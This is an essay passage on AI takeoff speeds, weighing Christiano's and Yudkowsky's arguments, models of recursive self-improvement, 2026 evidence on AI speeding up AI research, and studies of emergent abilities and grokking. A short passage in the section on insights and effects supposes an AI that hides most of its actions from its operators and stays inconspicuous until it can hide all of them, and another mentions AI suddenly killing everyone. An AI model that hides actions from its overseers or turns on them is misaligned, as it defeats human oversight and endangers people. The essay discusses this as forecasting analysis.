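The largest changes in human power came long after the brain reached its present size. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering for about 96% of our species' history. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to the intelligence of groups, through innovations such as language.

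In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to about 100 chimps and 100 two-year-old children. On physical problems, involving space, quantities and causes, both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else, the children got about 74% right and the chimps about half that. At that age, the children's main advantage was in learning from others. The experimenters were human, which may have put the chimps at a disadvantage, and human adults would do far better than toddlers on the physical problems.

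Lewis Dean and colleagues found a similar difference in 2012 with a puzzle box whose three stages each built on the one before. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimps had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of small children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught and copied each other.

A small improvement in copying can greatly increase what a group knows. Suppose each generation makes the same number of inventions and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total then settles at

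knowledge = inventions per generation ÷ (1 − share passed on)

A group that makes one invention per generation ends up with two inventions if it passes on half its knowledge, ten if it passes on 90%, and a hundred if it passes on 99%. The same arithmetic applied to the neutrons in Fermi's pile as the pile approached the critical point. If existing inventions also make new ones easier, the total can keep growing indefinitely.

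Without this inheritance, even a clever person may be unable to feed themselves. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, partly because they did not prepare nardoo, a local plant, the way the people living there did. Their companion John King survived because those people took him in.

We can't split the credit between culture and individual intelligence into percentages, because people need intelligence to learn and improve what others pass on. But if our ancestors jumped ahead by crossing a threshold in how well they copied one another, AI may not make a similar jump. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and culture let our ancestors start passing it on. AI developers can already copy a program perfectly and train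 new systems on what people have written.

Culture also strengthens the claim that evolution was selecting for something else. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that culture did not raise fitness quickly enough for evolution to favour it, whereas people building AI want usefulness, which culture provides. An ape that is slightly better at copying gains little when its neighbours know almost nothing worth copying. On this view, the important difference between people and evolution is what they optimise for, and people need not be better optimisers.

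Yudkowsky's point about generality still holds. Culture can explain how physics reached a student today, but the student still needs a brain that can learn it, and evolution never selected brains for their ability to learn physics. Alexander still thought the comparison with apes should carry little weight.

### What would favour each side

Some of the missing evidence is biological. Christiano's account would gain support if small genetic or social changes made some animal much better at accumulating culture, because that would show that an easy improvement had been available but had not evolved. Evidence that hominins faced strong selection for flexible problem-solving for a long time with little result, and then gained it in many areas at once, would weaken the account. Stone tools are poor evidence of problem-solving ability, since a species can think of many things that it never makes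 out of stone.

AI offers a more direct test, because developers are now aiming at generality. Christiano should expect them to build weakly general systems that are already useful, then improve them step by step. Yudkowsky's argument would be stronger if a modest design change made a system far better at many unrelated tasks, including some that its developers had tried and failed to improve for years. He conceded in 2021 that gradient descent, which trains a network by many small adjustments, follows the gradual path somewhat more than evolution did.

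A jump on a task that nobody had worked on would be much weaker evidence that further jumps are likely. AI Impacts considered AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Some people had called it a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts said that this would raise its estimate of the chance of further jumps only if people had already been working on that ability. It had not investigated whether they had.

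## Whether a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects

Suppose that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody builds a slightly worse one. Christiano expects the slightly worse AI to raise economic growth and military strength almost as much. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky calls this a "massively invalid reasoning step", because a precursor can exist without having much effect.

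### Christiano's test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output, the total value of the goods and services people produce, doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows by about 3% a year. It would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

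Some quite abrupt accelerations count as slow takeoffs under this test. If annual growth rises from 3% to 15%, 75% and then 375% over three years, the takeoff is slow because output more than doubles in the four years ending with the 75% year. If growth instead rises from 3% to 30% and then 300%, the takeoff is fast because output grows by only about 42% in the four years before the 300% year.

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC in one set of estimates. Those estimates rely on rough guesses about ancient populations, and Christiano doubts them.

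Yudkowsky objects to using output at all. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, in which case output would give no warning. Output can also fail to reflect a large change in ability for a more ordinary reason. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, people can afford about 1.8 times as much of everything, but even if it makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, they can afford only about twice as much.

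### From insights to effects

Yudkowsky argues that an earlier AI using 19 of the 20 insights behind a very powerful one need not have 95% of its ability, and that even an AI with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. A vacuum cleaner with 19 of its 20 parts picks up no dust if the missing part is the motor. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, but it loses that reason once it can hide all of them.

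Yudkowsky asks for an example of an earlier cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, or an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a network of computers without a central company. When it began in January 2009, many of its ideas were at least ten years old. Hashcash, from 1997, made computers do time-consuming calculations to discourage spam, and Bitcoin uses similar calculations to protect its records. Two proposals from 1998, b-money and bit gold, described currencies with no central operator, but nobody put either into use. These two were the precursors closest to Bitcoin in design, and they had essentially no effect, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

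E-gold, a precursor that did the same job, was much more successful. It let people pay each other online with claims on gold in a vault, and by the mid-2000s it handled about $2 billion of payments a year. Bitcoin took several years to reach that level. But American prosecutors charged the company behind e-gold with money laundering in 2007, and Bitcoin had no such company to charge. Bitcoin's first version was also crude. In May 2010, a programmer gave 10,000 bitcoins to someone who would order him two pizzas. The final insight made later growth possible, but at first it let people pay for little that they couldn't already pay for.

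Amazon also had precursors. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online by 1992, three years before Amazon opened. Amazon grew very fast, but it started small, with sales of about $0.5 million in 1995, $16 million in 1996 and $148 million in 1997.

Market value exaggerates the difference between a company and its rivals. Suppose one online shop sells a book for £10 and another sells it for £9.90. Careful buyers may all choose the cheaper shop, so a 1% advantage could win it all their sales, even though each buyer saves only 10p. The effect is enormous for the two shops but small for the world. Amazon is therefore a better example of a small advantage deciding a contest than of a large jump in usefulness. If AIs compete with people for control, who wins may matter most.

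Christiano replies that he is willing to predict gradual change in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does and its scores on tests, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thinks these are the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answers that people can't tell from a smooth trend where the important thresholds are. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, which also takes one year, transforms society.

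Christiano also expects large investment to make jumps less likely. He said in 2021 that jumps are easier in areas where people have spent little, and that investors would put trillions of dollars into AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors, at least, have behaved more as Christiano expected. But a high valuation reflects hopes of future profit, and Yudkowsky had already pointed out that Bitcoin and Tesla soared in value without much effect on housing or steel.

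### When people do the last part of the job

Yudkowsky expects rules on deployment to hide much of the progress before very powerful AI. He notes that people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time when regulators take months to approve it. An AI may also be able to drive long before governments let it. An AI that needs no permission could have a sudden effect, even if its abilities had grown steadily.

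The same thing can happen without any rules, whenever people have to do part of a job. Suppose AI does its share faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (people's share + AI's share ÷ AI's speed)

where AI's speed is 10 if it works ten times as fast as people.

| Share of the job AI does | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
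| Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When AI is ten times as fast as people, a system that does 99% of the job gives 92% of the benefit of one that does it all. When AI is a thousand times as fast, the 99% system gives only 9% of the benefit. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful if AI takes over the last human tasks while it is only modestly faster than people. The assumption fails if AI becomes enormously faster while people still have to do the last task, because that task then limits the speed of the whole job.

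Christiano expects the first of these. He thinks that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be improving its output only modestly. Alexander agrees that AI will probably pass through the stages in between. He considers the objection that any AI able to do two thirds of the work in groundbreaking AI research could do all of it, and answers that surely in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

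### Reasons to expect a break at general AI

In 2018 AI Impacts examined eleven arguments that general AI in particular would bring a jump. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. Evolution seems to have found it quickly, and the mental steps needed to play Go may be enough for many other tasks. Finding this algorithm could produce a jump if researchers lack it, and if they already have it, they may only need more hardware.

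AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but few of them caused jumps. *Foom and Doom 1*, a recent defence of the idea that a much more powerful kind of AI could appear suddenly, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have large breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier. It gives two exceptions, wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that many people can overlook a simple improvement for a long time, but not that such an improvement is likely to be huge.

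AI Impacts answered the argument from mass copying with its example of the audio player. Another version of that argument is based on how much computation AI needs. Finding a design for general AI may take far more computation than training it, and training may take far more than running it, so whoever finds the design could then run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts again answers that these copies would replace somewhat worse software. This answer depends on the worse software existing and being nearly as useful, so it can't be evidence for either.

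The first general AI might instead start at a high level in some important new ability. AI Impacts replies by pointing to older metrics such as profit, and by arguing that people have general intelligence well short of the ideal. The human example shows that a weak general AI is possible, but not that engineers will build one before a strong one.

Another argument is that people dominate the world, so a machine that goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might suddenly become much more valuable. AI Impacts answers that people vary widely in skill, and that a machine will overtake them at different times on different tasks. This is a good answer for ordinary work, where an employer can use AI for bookkeeping this year and for contracts in three years. The answer is weaker for a contest with one winner, such as the one between the two online shops.

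An AI may also have uneven skills. By the time a driverless car is good enough at everything, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do when they navigate by computer. But it admits that this is hard with some strengths, such as very fast reactions, which a computer can't give to a human driver who keeps control of the wheel.

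Most of these answers rely on large jumps being rare, and in 2018 AI Impacts called their base rate "extremely low". Its later count of historical jumps makes the answers somewhat weaker than they seemed then, even though AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump, but the count doesn't strengthen any of the eleven arguments.

### How feedback can end abruptly

Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before because AI helps with the research.

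| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time (months) | Ability (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2nd | 9.6 | 21.6 | 4 |
| 5th | 4.9 | 40.3 | 32 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 53.6 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 0.2 | 59.3 | about 1 million |

The first ten doublings take about 54 months. All the later ones, however many there are, take about six more months in total. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but the last stage could still be very abrupt. Every version has a predecessor with half its ability, but the twentieth version's predecessor is only about five days older.

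The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If each doubling takes 120% as long as the last, the first ten take 26 years. If the figure is close to 100%, whether it is above or below makes little difference at first. Ten doublings take about 115 months at 99% and about 125 months at 101%.

Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In another exchange with Yudkowsky, he adds that AI will take over the work of improving itself when it is about as fast at it as people are. If people take a year to double AI's ability, AI should also take about a year when it overtakes them. He sees no reason for AI to remain slower than people until it can double its ability in ten seconds.

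Yudkowsky objected that the mediocre AI may come only a month, or an hour, before the better one. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a multiplication factor of 0.999 has a very different result from one of 1.001. Alexander found the comparison confusing because he could see no equivalent of the neutrons that a chain reaction loses.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, supplies one, which is that research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. His model compares this loss with the gain from better AI:

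R = (gain in research productivity × share that gets through) ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 6% more productive, but failed tests and slow reviews waste half of this gain. If the improvement also makes further progress 4% harder, R is 0.75, and its effects shrink with each new generation of AI. If they waste only 20% of the gain, R is 1.2, and the effects grow.

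In this model, further research can multiply the effects of a small improvement by at most R in each development cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects grow by at most 44% a year. If a cycle takes a week, they could grow more than ten-thousandfold in a year. Crossing the threshold is so dramatic in a bomb because each generation of neutrons is extremely short. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore works only if AI greatly shortens its own development cycle.

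In Burtsev's model, companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

Christiano does describe one way feedback could cause a hard takeoff. People might be unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability. If that later changed, they would start with a very capable system and skip the mediocre stages.

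### Sudden arrival and explosive aftermath

The researcher Ben Garfinkel separates the claim that very powerful AI will arrive suddenly from the claim that progress will become explosive afterwards. Either can be true without the other. A company might jump to human-level AI through one insight and then improve it slowly. Or AI might reach human level through many small steps and then, because it can do AI research, go far beyond that level within months. This feedback is mainly a reason to expect explosive progress afterwards, and is little help in predicting whether the first human-level AI will have useful predecessors.

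In Davidson's 2023 model, AI arrives gradually, and progress afterwards is fairly explosive. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI well beyond human level would follow within another year. He made this estimate before AI systems could do much research work, so he had to assume how much they would help with research.

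### How strong the loop was in 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence to use instead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, the strength of the loop is

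return to research × index points per unit of efficiency × gain in research effort per index point

and progress sustains its own acceleration if this is greater than 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the second number at 6.5, so a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. One more point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

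They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from around then had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, and one had found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

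At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. An initial 1% gain in research effort leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So the loop more than doubles the effect of any outside improvement, but the total is limited because each further gain is smaller than the last.

This estimate could be too high or too low. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs computers for experiments. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points may have added more. If the gain had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration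 in the near future. Their figure also comes from a survey about a different Claude model, Mythos Preview.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be short. If two steps in training an AI cost the same and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost cannot fall by more than half. Some new algorithms may also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which ability equals the amount of computation multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the quality of the algorithms and the amount of computation. With 10 units of computation, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computation also increases.

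The companies' own measurements show plenty of AI that is mediocre at AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep these agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are very useful, though it doesn't show that they speed up research by the same proportion.

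These figures fit Christiano's 2021 prediction that poor coding assistants would lead to slightly better ones, and that these would greatly speed up coding before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. They count against the idea that AI can't do a useful part of AI research until it can do all of it.

The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, which Anthropic gave access to internal data for 11 weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (between 1.3 and 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The speed-up began around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

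Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI must then have far more than doubled the speed of the research work itself, because it doesn't directly supply more chips or data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

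The evidence for the speed-up is better than the evidence for its cause. Anthropic's test scores show the faster progress, but the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company planned to sell its shares. Even if AI did cause most of the speed-up, this wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Burtsev notes that progress can be fast below the threshold and slow just above it. Even a loop with a strength of 0.56 speeds up progress. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to measure how much each new model adds to research over several generations.

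AI's effect on research has so far been much easier to see than its effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI may get better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, well before it gets better at most paid work. AI research could then speed up several times over while world output grew at its usual 3%, and Christiano's four-year doubling might not come first.

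## Whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers often build the same design in many sizes, so researchers can compare a model directly with slightly worse versions of it. The usual measure of a model's errors is its *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. If that probability was 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it was 20%, the loss is 1.6. The average loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train for longer, and researchers have followed this trend as scale increased more than ten-millionfold.

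On some of the tasks people use language models for, however, the trend looked very different. Small models failed almost completely, somewhat larger ones did no better, and then performance rose steeply within a narrow range of sizes.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters.

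When models repeatedly failed at a task, experts could misjudge the cause. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

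### Scoring whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the p^n formula used earlier for ENIAC's vacuum tubes gives the model's score:

| Accuracy per symbol | 50% | 80% | 95% |
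|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong symbols | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

The first improvement, from 50% to 80%, removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. The second removes half as many errors but adds 49 points. Longer answers need higher accuracy per symbol. This may explain why GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for four- and five-digit sums, as Wei and colleagues found.

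Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of addition problems right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and with that score it would look the same as a model that can't add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the wrong symbols in each answer, performance improved steadily with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

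Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two answers rises from 45% to 49% and then to 51%, its score on that question stays at zero and then jumps to one. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities instead.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. This percentage would mean less if most of the tests used those two methods anyway. A few jumps should also appear by chance, because at least 220 tests, about 40 scoring methods and about ten families of models give some 88,000 combinations to search.

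### What the scoring does not explain

Someone making a bank transfer needs every digit of the account number to be right. For them, a rise from 11% to 60% in the share of fully correct answers is a real and sudden gain in usefulness, even though the errors per symbol fell gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best score depends on what people want. A forecaster can still track accuracy per symbol, as with the crash rate of driverless taxis, but using it to estimate the share of fully correct answers will give only a rough figure because errors in real answers are not independent.

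Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They found that the loss on six of the emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also thought that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, since some occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

Some jumps remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese, during training. The models' scores and the probability they gave to the right answer both began to improve only once their general loss had fallen below a certain level.

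Some tasks are also impossible for a small model. A transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text in a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers, depending on its difficulty. A model with even one layer too few can't solve it, whatever the scoring method. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out such cases, and claimed only that some of the reported jumps were artefacts.

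### How a small network learned to add

The best-understood sudden change happens during the training of a single small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

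In one experiment, a model trained on sums quickly got all of them right but failed on almost all the sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the steep rise, because the model's loss, a continuous measure of error, also fell sharply on the unseen sums.

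Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network represented numbers as rotations, much like those of a clock hand. On a clock, one can add 9 and 5 by turning the hand nine hours and then five more, which leaves it at 2. The network used rotations at five different speeds. At any one speed, some wrong answer looks almost as good as the right one. Only the right answer fits all five rotations exactly, so adding up the evidence from all five makes it stand out.

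The researchers then looked at copies of the network saved earlier in training and found three stages. First, the network memorised the training sums. Next, the rotations inside it gradually grew stronger, while its accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Finally, the memorised answers faded, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply.

The memorised answers faded because of *weight decay*, a common training method that pushes a network's parameters towards zero. A general rule can produce the right answers with smaller parameters than a list of memorised sums, so this pressure favours the rule once the network has learned it. When the researchers trained networks without any such pressure, grokking did not occur.

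They tracked the hidden progress by measuring how well the network could add using only the five rotations, and how much it depended on them, which they tested by removing them. Both measurements changed steadily before the jump. In the finished network, removing the rotations reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of possible rotation speeds slightly improved performance.

This is strong evidence that a worse version of an ability can grow inside a network before any ordinary test detects it. But the researchers knew which rotations to measure only because they had already studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI, notes that such measures typically come from hindsight. By contrast, Fermi's group could use neutron counts to predict when the Chicago pile would go critical because it knew beforehand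 what to count.

### Different results from the same training

Before training, developers set a model's parameters to random values. Most studies of scale train only one model of each size, so a lucky or unlucky random start can look like an effect of size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 different random starts at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

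To see how this can look like a jump, suppose that every model either learns a skill completely or not at all, and that its chance of learning it rises steadily with size:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the skill | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Most likely result of one run | Fails | Fails | Fails | Learns | Learns | Learns |

If a company trains one model at each of six sizes, the most likely result is three failures followed by three successes. A company that saw this would probably conclude that the skill requires size 4. But the chance of this exact sequence is only about one in six, and another company might see the skill appear, disappear and return as its models get larger.

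The models still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, which is a continuous quantity, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. There was also a true threshold, since successful runs first appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers or a certain width, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, training 60 models of that size gives about a 95% chance of at least one success, while training one will probably give none.

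Nobody can afford to train the largest models 60 times, so Zhao and colleagues took existing language models, replaced part of their upper layers with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was multiple-choice questions, the models with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about 25% or higher. The split was therefore largely between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that had not, so it is weaker evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

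The point in training at which a model gains an ability also varies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to continue with 9. All the models of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between runs.

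The skill appeared when the models learned which part of the earlier text to attend to. To continue a repeated sequence after an 8, for example, a model has to find the previous 8 and copy what came after it. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first saved copy of a model that had the skill and put them into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy then showed most of the skill, so it already had nearly everything else it needed.

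Unlike the rotations in the adding network, the attention patterns themselves seem to have changed abruptly. The saved copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps, so the change took less than 1% of the training. The experiment tested each skill mainly on a single example, and the models were tiny by the standards of 2026.

### Forecasts from smaller models

If smaller models have worse versions of an ability, researchers should be able to use them to predict how larger models will perform. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 18 (39%). Sudden jumps don't account for all of the other 28. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others the results went up and down or were too noisy to show a trend.

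Performance on the same task could also change with scale differently in different studies. On one test of common sense, it rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues concluded that researchers have to check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

Later methods did better, at least on average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula can relate test accuracy directly to training computation, if the amount of text per parameter stays the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict other models' later results from their earlier ones. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard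 S-shaped curve.

An ability is hardest to predict when all the small models score near zero on the test for it, because many different curves fit those scores. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses this by giving models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a lower level of general skill. Researchers can measure how this level changes with the amount of extra training, then estimate what it would be with almost none.

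van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the models hints instead. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each word. They then fitted one curve to all the results:

accuracy = S(a × log of training computation + b × amount of help + c)

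Here S is an S-shaped curve, and a, b and c are numbers the researchers estimate from the small models. The formula treats help as a substitute for scale. If seeing half a solution improves a small model's score as much as a thousandfold increase in computation, the improved score indicates what a model a thousand times larger could do without help. To forecast the larger model's score, the researchers set the amount of help to zero.

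The researchers tested a series of models called Delphi on school-level maths problems, with and without hints. Without hints, scores stayed near zero until training reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

| Forecast | Error without hints | Error with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, from models with at most a thousandth of the computation | 13 points | under 3 points |
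| Qwen2.5, from the two smallest models | 88 points | 3 points |
| Median across all the forecasts | 21 points | 4.3 points |

The largest Delphi model actually scored 25.9%. In the Qwen2.5 case, which used a harder maths competition, the standard method predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

Random starts also affected the error here. With the stronger model's help, the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

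These are good results, but the larger models already existed, and the researchers only withheld those models' scores from the calculation. The main comparison also left out families in which every model scored zero, so it gives little information about false alarms. When a stronger model helps choose the words, some of the success is due to that model.

Still, the small Delphi models had a weak form of the ability, which the unaided test did not detect. It was too weak to be useful for tutoring maths, but it was enough to predict the performance of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The method requires a set of problems with worked solutions, so it can only reveal an ability that somebody has already thought to test.

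## How smooth AI progress has been

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The match drew enormous attention, partly because many people thought of chess as a test of general intelligence. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which tracks the best ordinary chess program on a Swedish ranking from 1984 to 2018, finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

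### Chess and photographs

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which only the difference between two players matters:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

The largest step in the Swedish chess computer ranking came in 2008 and was equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. The organisers had moved some programs to a much faster computer, and the average program gained 120 points at about that time. (A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win.) *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) attributes the step to the new hardware. But a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, arrived at the same time, and AI Impacts notes that this program also caused large jumps in two rankings that had not changed their hardware.

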